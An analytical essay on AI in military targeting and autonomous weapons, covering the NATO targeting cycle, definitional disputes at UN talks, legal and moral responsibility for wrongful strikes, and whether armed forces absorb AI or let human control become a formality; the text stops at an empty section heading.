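# AI in weapons systems: state control of force and accountability for its use

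## What AI does in weapons, and who controls and answers for armed force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets and to choose the means of attack, and some weapons select and fire on a target with no further human decision. This raises the old question of who commands armed force. *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, provides a common starting point by defining the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory.

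In Weber's definition, others may use force, but only because the state permits it. A householder may fight off a burglar, for example, and a security firm may arm its guards. The state must also claim its monopoly "successfully", so a government whose claim half the country ignores has lost part of what makes it a state. Weber also argued that rulers built modern states partly by taking the means of war out of private hands, such as those of feudal vassals, who brought their own horses and weapons to war.

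State control of force, as it bears on AI weapons, means that political leaders direct the armed forces, commanders direct their weapons, and no one outside the state wields comparable force. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The first fails in a coup, and the second fails when an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. The third fails where a militia or a cartel has enough coercive capacity (the ability to compel others by armed force or the threat of it) to defy the government. AI most directly affects the second condition, because it includes decisions about what to shoot at.

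### From intelligence to strike

That decision is seldom a single act. Militaries speak of a targeting cycle, or kill chain, which runs from intelligence on a possible target to the strike and its assessment. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's version in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In planned operations, Sari explains, the cycle works as a series of filters, each of which removes some candidate targets.

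The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing political body, first decides which sets of targets may be attacked, and the commander issues guidance on what the strikes should achieve. Analysts then search drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications for people and objects of interest. Sensors collect far more than analysts can look at, so this search is the most obvious job for AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes vision models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live feeds, other models that sift phone calls, radio broadcasts and social media posts, and large language models that companies advertise for drafting briefings.

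An analyst who finds something of interest has to describe what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. If the description is good enough, the item goes on a list of candidate targets. Software can help by comparing an object's physical or technical signature with that of a known class of military equipment, and some armed forces reportedly also use it to rank the candidates. Before it alerts an analyst, Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references phone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Deciding whether an informant is credible is much harder to automate, because it depends on context that nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

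In the legal review that comes next, reviewers ask whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Some objects go on a restricted list, which sets conditions on any attack, and others go on a no-strike list. Later, planners estimate the harm to civilians, weigh it against the expected military gain, and choose a weapon with both in mind. Software can support this stage by checking a nomination against several independent sources of data. Officially, people still make the legal classification and weigh the harm against the gain.

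Staff rank the remaining targets by priority, and the joint force commander approves the list by signing it. Programs that generate and rank courses of action can influence what the commander receives, but the commander still signs. The list then goes to the air, land or naval command that will carry out the strikes. Before launch, the crew must confirm by eye or sensor that they have found the approved target. An autonomous weapon takes over this last stage. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile and attacks if they match.

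After the strike, analysts assess what it hit and whether to strike again. Some weapons do part of this assessment automatically. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used against incoming missiles since 1980, checks whether it has destroyed the target.

When targets are found during an operation, staff and crews apply the same criteria in less time and often with less information about the target. Sari expects autonomous weapons' work to resemble this shorter process more than the planned one, since a drone or missile has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters. Sari finds AI at every stage of both processes, but no system that performs all of target selection. The software sometimes informs a decision that is still open and sometimes leaves the operator little to do but confirm.

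### Software that advises and weapons that fire

Most of the AI in the cycle is in decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate decision trees. Developers now train them on data.

The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. The name now usually refers to the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that the US military uses for targeting and for command and control. It combines intelligence from many sources so that staff can review possible targets and pass them on to the units that strike. US Central Command has used it in the war with Iran. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers on the subject, argue in the Council on Foreign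 Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that such systems are not weapons, because people decide whether to go ahead and other people then use a weapon, which may or may not be autonomous.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It may use the same technology as a system that cannot attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), points out that a vision system can draw an operator's attention to an object without being able to act on it. The same vision system becomes part of a weapon if it is connected to a trigger.

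In July 2026 the US Marine Corps bought Bullfrog, a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun at drones, for a two-vehicle air-defence unit, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The US Army and Navy already use it. Much of its appeal is the price. The United States has been firing interceptors that can cost about $4 million at Iranian Shahed drones that can cost around $35,000, while Bullfrog's maker advertises a cost per kill as low as $10.

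The maker, Allen Control Systems, sells Bullfrog as an "autonomous weapon system", but whether it is one depends on how the operator uses it. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* reports that the gun finds, identifies and tracks a target by itself, but an operator must approve the shot. Company footage shows it moving from targets in the air to targets on the ground, but the firm says software protections stop it from attacking people, or any other designated target, fully autonomously. The defence publisher Janes, however, describes the system as fully autonomous, with a human "on the loop". These descriptions may refer to different settings of the same gun.

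Three phrases about human control recur throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only monitor and stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition based on the operator's power to override the robot. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after the weapon is activated.

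When Bullfrog needs an operator's approval to fire, it is an in-the-loop system, so it falls outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx fits that definition better. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator can switch on the algorithm and let it shoot at incoming missiles when there are too many. The crew is then on the loop. Israel's Harpy is more autonomous. Its operators launch it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval.

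The Phalanx can change category when it is switched to another mode, so the labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same point about the official US categories, several of which can apply to one system depending on its mode. The labels are still useful for describing a change of policy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance. The new guidance describes current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical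 operational decisions.

The labels don't show whether the person has enough knowledge or time to make a real decision. Many states and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which means having enough understanding, time and power to direct or stop an attack. US policy has a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't specify a point at which a person must decide.

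*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) observes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack. With a decision support system, somebody has to act on the mistake first. How much protection that gives depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

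### Why definitions of autonomous weapons differ

Under the US Defense Department's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons with a supervisor who can step in, but doesn't have to, also count. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses similar wording. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and show that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radars and, on some readings, landmines. Sari would exclude landmines because they react to whatever steps on them rather than choosing a target. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

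Other definitions are narrower. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could make this statement. The ministry has since softened the wording.

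Lundgren and Wood object on different grounds to a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood argue that no armed force could test such a machine well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition presupposes the case for a ban. That seems right about a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field, but it is less convincing about one that changes only its internal states, since ordinary software does that all the time.

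The choice of definition therefore determines what a ban would cover. A wide definition would include weapons that navies have relied on for forty years, and few of the governments that own them would sign the ban. If the definition is narrow, a government can support a ban without giving anything up. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That is sensible advice for an engineer or a procurement office, but a treaty that bans autonomous weapons has to define which weapons count as autonomous.

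Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of their argument over which weapons should count has been about the choice between "and" and "or". In 2019 their expert group spoke of autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target. Later drafts moved towards "and", because some delegations feared that "or" would cover homing missiles already in lawful use. Opponents objected that if a weapon must perform all three functions by itself to count, a government could escape the rules by having someone approve the machine's choices without scrutinising them.

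On 4 September 2026 the group settled on a text covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. The text joins the three functions with "and". The group calls it a characterization, which commits states to less than a definition would. In a working paper the month before, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states not to weaken or narrow the characterization then under discussion (ICRC, 2026).

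Sari thinks the agreed wording is in some ways broader than its drafters may have wanted. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded things like a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The agreed phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, on a literal reading, a sensor or a piece of analytical software in a military network could count as part of a weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons. That would also blur the line between decision support and weapons.

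The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic was partly about what counts as a "fully autonomous" weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommends updating the official terms instead of replacing them.

### Who answers for a strike

Suppose a drone destroys a lorry full of civilians because its software matched the lorry to the profile of a mobile rocket launcher. The question "Who is responsible?" can mean four different things, and the answer may differ for each.

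They may mean the state. Under international law, a state answers for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The injured side has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an obligation, but usually not that any particular person meant harm. In the lorry case, the obligation most likely to matter is the duty in Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari stresses that this duty applies to the particular lorry, so it is not enough that rocket launchers in general are lawful targets. A state in breach must stop and make reparation, for example by paying compensation. Compensation may be hard to obtain, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

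They may mean a war criminal. Criminal law deals with individuals and requires a state of mind as well as an act. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the prosecution must normally prove intent and knowledge. A person commits the crime of attacking civilians by intentionally directing an attack at them, and the crime of disproportionate attack by launching one knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An operator who honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher has committed neither crime. Carelessness is generally not enough. Courts have differed on recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while judges at the International Criminal Court have read their own statute more strictly. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined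 that court, although it can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory. Their own courts can also try soldiers under national law.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they did not order if their forces committed them because the commander failed to control them properly. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, repress them or refer them for prosecution. In 2018 appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader convicted two years earlier over his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic, largely because they rejected the finding that he had failed to take such measures. Article 28 also applies only if somebody under the commander's control has committed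 a crime. Lawyers disagree about what follows when a machine made the error and no subordinate had a guilty mind.

Finally, people may mean moral blame. Philosophers commonly hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing. Moral blame and legal responsibility can therefore differ. A state can owe compensation for the lorry when no individual deserves blame, and an operator who approved the strike without looking at the picture may deserve a good deal of blame without having committed a war crime. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn, whose behaviour their makers and users may be unable to predict. With weapons, there would be a gap if a machine caused wrongful harm and no person met the conditions for blame. For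 example, the developers might have tested the drone properly, the commander might have sent it to a suitable area, and the operator might have had no reason to doubt it, yet it still attacked the lorry.

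## The view that armed forces absorb AI and the state keeps control

The lorry case assumes a familiar kind of army, with an operator, a commander and a state behind the drone. One view is that this arrangement will last, because armies, police forces and intelligence services are among the institutions that technology disrupts least. On this view, they buy the new machines, write rules for them and keep taking orders from the same people.

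The claim has no obvious author in that broad form. Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, comes closest in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), where he predicts that "the future of military AI will resemble its past in many ways". But he was asking whether automation works in war, and did not compare armies with banks or newspapers. A defense of the broader claim has to combine facts about how states buy and command force with two arguments about what AI requires of its users.

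### Why armies are hard to displace

A firm with a better attack drone can't disrupt an army the way Netflix disrupted video shops, by taking its customers. The state is the main lawful buyer of weapons, and a firm that wants to sell them abroad generally needs an export licence from its own government, so the newcomer becomes a contractor. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that when the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new drone command in September 2026, the special guests included Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons start-up Anduril. This argument is stronger for missiles than for AI, because AI models and small drones also have a large civilian market. Lindsay expects armed forces to rely more and more on civilian technology and skills.

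Law and rank decide who may order force, and better machines don't change that. A targeting program may find rocket launchers more reliably than any colonel, but soldiers have no duty to obey it, and the firm that wrote it can't order a strike. Police powers of arrest and the warrants that let intelligence services tap telephones also come from law rather than technical ability. Commercial satellite firms and amateur investigators now publish discoveries that only spies could have made in the 1980s, but while they compete with intelligence services for information, they have gained none of those services' legal powers.

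When an army loses a war, whatever replaces it is usually another army. A country that is merely dissatisfied with its army has no alternative to turn to, so it has to reform the one it has. The exceptions are places where a militia or a cartel already outguns the police.

Armies also buy slowly and hold on to old habits. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June 2025, the opening remarks cited the Comanche helicopter, the Crusader howitzer and Future Combat Systems as part of a growing list of US Army modernisation programmes that had failed since 2000. A month later, Hegseth admitted in a memo that US units lacked the small lethal drones "the modern battlefield requires", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command* reports that in 2026 an Army unit in Europe that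 had specialised in drone warfare received orders to become an ordinary infantry battalion again, and that members of Congress from both parties then asked the Army to explain.

Slow procurement gives lawyers, trainers and legislators time to fit a weapon into existing rules, which helps explain why command structures outlast the weapons they control. But it doesn't guarantee that they will continue to do so, because an army that changes slowly in peacetime may have to change very fast in a war.

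Some history also supports continuity. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that armies in contact with the enemy advance hardly any faster than they did two centuries ago. Napoleon's army covered about 14 kilometres a day on the way to Moscow in 1812, and Hitler's about 10 in 1941. This is a good reason not to expect too much from engines and radios, but it has little bearing on command. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) points out that gunpowder and aviation each required major changes in military doctrine and in the arms industry. Armed forces survived those changes as institutions, although much within them was replaced.

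### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The best-known argument that people will stay important comes from Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, whose *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) develops an idea from their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is available, so recognising a tank in a photograph counts. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning has made prediction cheap. When a good becomes cheap, people want more of whatever they use with it, which is why cheaper bread helps to sell butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect cheap prediction to raise the demand for human judgement.

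Suppose the software puts the probability *p* that the lorry is a rocket launcher at 92 per cent. The commander counts holding fire as zero, destroying a launcher as a gain of 1, and killing a lorry-load of civilians as a loss of *L*. Firing has a positive expected value only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so *p* must exceed *L*/(1 + *L*). A commander who sets *L* at 9 needs 90 per cent and fires, while one who sets it at 19 needs 95 per cent and holds. Both have the same picture and the same software, but they have to set *L* by their own judgement. The law of war requires more than this calculation, but the division of labour is the one that Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind.

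If software produces a thousand such estimates a day where analysts used to produce ten, people have a thousand judgements to make. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect even junior soldiers to need to understand local politics and to have enough technical skill to notice when an estimate is based on bad data. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war.

Their own essay contains a way out of this conclusion. If the commander can fix *L* in advance for every lorry, a single act of judgement covers all thousand cases and the machine can do the rest. That gives an organisation a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. Where cases differ too much for a rule, people lower down have to decide them one at a time. The 2020 essay sorts military tasks on this basis:

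| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Armies are tempted to automate targeting because its goal looks clear, but the data may be too poor for automation to be safe.

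The underlying economics doesn't guarantee people a larger role either. In the model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), better prediction makes judgement more valuable as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction makes automatic decisions possible. The model also concerns the value of judgement, and an army may use very little judgement even when it is valuable. A headquarters that has a thousand estimates a day and only six trained officers may act on estimates without applying much judgement to them.

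Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about systems that make predictions and leave the choice to people. The Pentagon's newer AI Acceleration Strategy, as the War Department summarises it, includes "battle management agents", and an agent can recommend a course of action as well as estimate what is in a picture. Such software could even propose a value for *L*. It would then supply the judgement, but only because an identifiable member of the armed forces had decided to let it.

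### Why war is a hard place for AI to work

Lindsay's 2023 article gives a different reason to expect continuity: much military AI will not work very well. Commercial AI succeeds where institutions have already put the world in order. A ride-hailing firm can automate its routes and billing because maps follow common standards, it has records of many earlier trips, and it can rely on contracts, courts and shared technical protocols. Even with this support, a driver still has to deal with the traffic.

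Most of this is missing in war. Enemies hide, bluff and change their methods. Wars are rare, and each differs from the last, so there is little data to train on. People on the same side disagree about what the war is for and which targets are acceptable, which makes it hard to give a machine a clear goal. Lindsay examines eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, and finds that war complicates all of them. One condition is that what the system learns should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as people commonly assume, it will make that condition harder to meet. Another is that the task should tolerate error. Armies make mistakes constantly, which suggests that war meets this condition, but a hostage rescue allows very few.

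Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that the Reagan administration planned in the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he believed nobody could make the software trustworthy. The designers could not know the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance, and could not test the system under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. As an example, Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

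On this account, automation should go furthest in the military work most like office work, such as supply, personnel and medical administration. Police and internal security services should find AI easier to use than armies do, because they work within one legal and administrative order with stable records. Lindsay expects AI to make strong institutions stronger, and sees its most promising political use in combining surveillance and censorship with internal security operations. That supports the claim that the state keeps control of force, though it won't reassure people living under authoritarian governments.

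The contrast between commerce and war is too sharp in places, as Lindsay partly concedes. Geography, doctrine and habit make some kinds of combat regular enough to automate, and a front line that moves slowly for years gives both armies a lot of video to learn from. Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in the Reuters report *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, published by The Straits Times, but that figure doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. The use of Maven in the war with Iran doesn't prove that such systems perform well, but it shows that doubts about their performance haven't kept them out of targeting. The argument from poor performance is therefore now weaker than the argument from judgement.

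Lindsay expects armed forces to last but to become larger and harder to run. More AI means more data to manage, more units to coordinate and more people to keep the software running. An enemy who can't beat the system will try to corrupt its data or move the fight somewhere its designers did not foresee, and people will then have to adapt the system.

### Three measures of disruption

Whether armed forces have absorbed AI depends on what counts as disruption, and three measures seem useful. The first is organisation, meaning who commands whom, and in particular whether an order to use force now goes through different people. The second is procedure, meaning the steps, approvals and time between a piece of intelligence and a strike. The third is dependence on outsiders, meaning whether the force could keep fighting in the same way if a supplier withdrew. A military may change very little in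 organisation but a great deal in procedure and dependence on outsiders.

The largest organisational change so far is the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 and a four-star officer will lead. Under a memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026), the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's launch. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team.

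The command is to have "service-like authorities", an unusual phrase in the American system. The services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit, train and equip forces. The 11 combatant commands then use those forces in a region or for a particular task. A command with service-like authorities does some of both. US Special Operations Command is the obvious precedent, since it has flexible powers to buy its own equipment. In May 2026 the Pentagon was still planning a lesser, "sub-unified" drone command, and Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) suggested Special Operations Command as its natural parent. According to Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), under the founding memo for the present plan the command is to get directed manpower, a budget, buying powers and separate careers for officers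 and enlisted personnel.

Much of this looks like absorption. The United States has responded to new kinds of warfare in this way before. It decided to raise the status of Cyber Command in 2017 and created Space Command in 2019. Ryan reports that the new headquarters will support existing regional commands such as Central Command, so it is not meant to replace the officers who now direct operations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component. The critics' objections also fit the absorption view, which would predict roughly the ordinary bureaucratic problems they describe. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, which concerns the Senate's version of the plan, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities predicts duplicated functions, and Justin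 Logan of the Cato Institute expects the command to act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems".

The case for disruption rests on money and on how the Pentagon buys. For 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from which the idea of a command grew. The group started with $225 million, and the new request is larger than the one for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Hegseth also wants front-line units to have more say over spending and to work with engineers and companies in quick cycles. Exercises, and combat where possible, will show which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). These changes would affect how the armed forces decide what to build, but would not by themselves change who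 may order a strike.

The new combatant command is not yet certain, because its start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*) and it also needs authority from Congress. Under the November memo, however, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. That power may matter more for state control of force than the new headquarters does. If the secretary used it, the armed forces would still answer to political leaders, but Congress would not have agreed to what the command may do.

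Ukraine is a useful comparison because it has reorganised its forces during a war. It created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024, and Russia later set up its own. The Ukrainian branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, was a businessman before the full-scale invasion and made his name by building up a drone unit. Ukraine was fighting for survival, with weapons changing from month to month, and it gave this successful outsider a command inside the armed forces. Brovdi has said that a drone is sometimes outdated before the army has finished buying it. Ryan therefore emphasises new ways for lower-level units to deal with manufacturers, but adds that these dealings still need safeguards against corruption. The war has changed Ukraine's military organisation in a fairly conventional way and its supply methods much more radically, and both countries' armies still answer to their governments.

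In the United States, military procedure has already changed more than organisational structure. The April 2026 targeting guidance foresees a shift to a human on the loop. If that becomes normal practice, commanders' work will change even though their posts remain the same.

The third measure is the hardest for the absorption view. Armies have always depended on arms makers, but a shell still works if its maker goes bankrupt, whereas targeting software needs updates, data and computers that may belong to the supplier. The dispute with Anthropic has shown that an AI firm may also try to limit how the military uses its product. Suppliers are advising on strategy too. By 28 January 2027, Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future war, will identify gaps in US capabilities and propose ways to fill them. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the study's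 co-leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon, so both men could have a financial interest in what it recommends.

### What an intact chain of command can hide

Critics of the absorption view can accept nearly everything so far and still object that it focuses on the chain of command, which establishes who may give an order but not who shaped the choice. In the lorry example, the commander still signs. But an engineer may have set the software to show only targets above 90 per cent, perhaps as a default that nobody at headquarters has ever discussed, and has then in effect chosen *L*. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognise the difficulty, since for them the open question about any AI system is who makes the judgements behind it, and when.

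Commanders have never decided alone, as a defender of this view can point out. Staff officers choose what goes into a briefing, and Weber himself observed that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts. But staff officers belong to the chain of command, so a general can question them, overrule them and end their careers. The general usually has no such power over a programmer at a software company, and may not know that the programmer made a choice.

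Speed makes the objection stronger. The Hoover Institution essay argues for continuity, but it also warns that faster operations will increase the pressure to take people out of decisions altogether. A government could give in to that pressure without abolishing any posts. A commander who studies each target and rejects a fifth of them holds the same post as one who approves every target without review. Telling them apart requires records of who set the software's thresholds, how many recommendations the commander rejected, and how long each approval took.

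## The view that human control becomes a formality and no one can be held responsible

Critics of military AI expect commanders to end up approving every target without review. They argue that machines propose so many targets, so fast and with so little explanation, that the person who approves an attack can't check it. They also argue that if nobody controls what a machine does, it is unjust to blame anybody for it, so nobody will answer for some wrongful deaths. The first argument supports the second because it weakens the objection that a person still approves the strike.

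### Approval without a check

The longest record of weak human control comes from air defence. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, traces it to the 1960s, when militaries concluded that crews were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Her *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) describes France's Crotale system, in which software handles every decision in detecting and tracking a target. The operator has limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

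Bode finds that this kind of work puts operators in a poor position to judge. They have almost nothing to do for long periods and then have to act at once, often with only a couple of seconds to decide and no clear picture of the situation. The system is too complex for them to follow fully, so they may misread its behaviour. According to Bode, these problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

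In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had mistaken for an anti-radar missile. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* uses the incident to show that a human in the loop may be able to do little. The crew decided to launch, but had no separate information that would have let them doubt the system. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriots had been operating with too much autonomy.

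Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had independent grounds for doubt in 1983, when an early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. He judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the system showed. The Patriot crew was also in the loop but had no independent grounds to doubt its system.

The number of targets can also leave officers too little time to check each one. If software proposes a thousand targets a day and six officers share them over a ten-hour shift, they have at most 3.6 minutes per target on average. In Gaza, Israeli operators reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each AI-generated target. An army could hire more officers, but it usually buys such software to handle more targets with the staff it has. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes a similar point about a program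 that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert could check every diagnosis.

More staff and time would not solve the problem of opacity. An officer can look again at a photograph of a supposed tank. But if a model has flagged a man as a fighter because of patterns in his telephone records, the officer may have nothing to check the output against. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode says that people in this position may be merely rubber-stamping the output, and that some have as little as ten seconds to decide. She thinks designers have to decide before a system enters service how operators can question it, because little can change afterwards.

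*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives reasons to doubt that armed forces will choose slower systems that leave more room for judgement. Fighting is getting faster, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, its rivals have a strong reason to build them too. There is some sign of this in Ukraine. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

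### How practice lowers the standard

Governments could set a minimum standard of human control and hold to it, but Bode and her fellow political scientist Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces are already setting a lower one through what they do. Their paper *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) distinguishes fundamental norms about what is right, such as the rule against attacking civilians, from procedural norms about what works inside an organisation, such as efficiency or obedience to orders. Diplomats debate the fundamental norms in public.

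Bode and Huelss think that procedures can change what principles mean as well as put them into effect. Suppose a navy buys an air-defence system because it stops missiles, and its crews get used to approving the system's output within seconds. Other navies then buy similar systems. After twenty years, "human control" in practice means those few seconds of approval, and new systems only have to meet that standard, even though no government has argued for it and no conference has adopted it.

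Bode and Huelss (2017) use the drone as their main precedent. Once the United States had armed drones, it used them for targeted killing abroad so often that the practice came to look normal, although its legality remained in dispute. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that the government considered a threat. They also mention the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had agreed on.

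At the UN talks, states that own automated air defences have kept these weapons out of the discussion by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems". Delegates therefore negotiate over meaningful human control without examining the weapons that have most shaped its meaning. Manufacturers can also change how they describe a weapon. The Turkish firm STM had advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias autonomously, and STM replied that an operator fully performs its missions.

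However, practice doesn't always lower standards. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before many states agreed to ban them in 1997. A military can also conclude that it has given a machine too much autonomy, as the Pentagon panel on the Patriot did. Bode and Huelss themselves note that the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes, partly because officers dislike handing attack decisions to software. When a missile is seconds from a ship, the crew may never have had time for fuller control, so a quick approval need not mean that control has declined.

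The theory would have better support if armed forces accepted the same degree of control for strikes on people or in cities as they had for missiles at sea. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting guidance comes close, since it describes an expected move to a human on the loop, but it doesn't show that the idea came from air defence.

### Why nobody may deserve the blame

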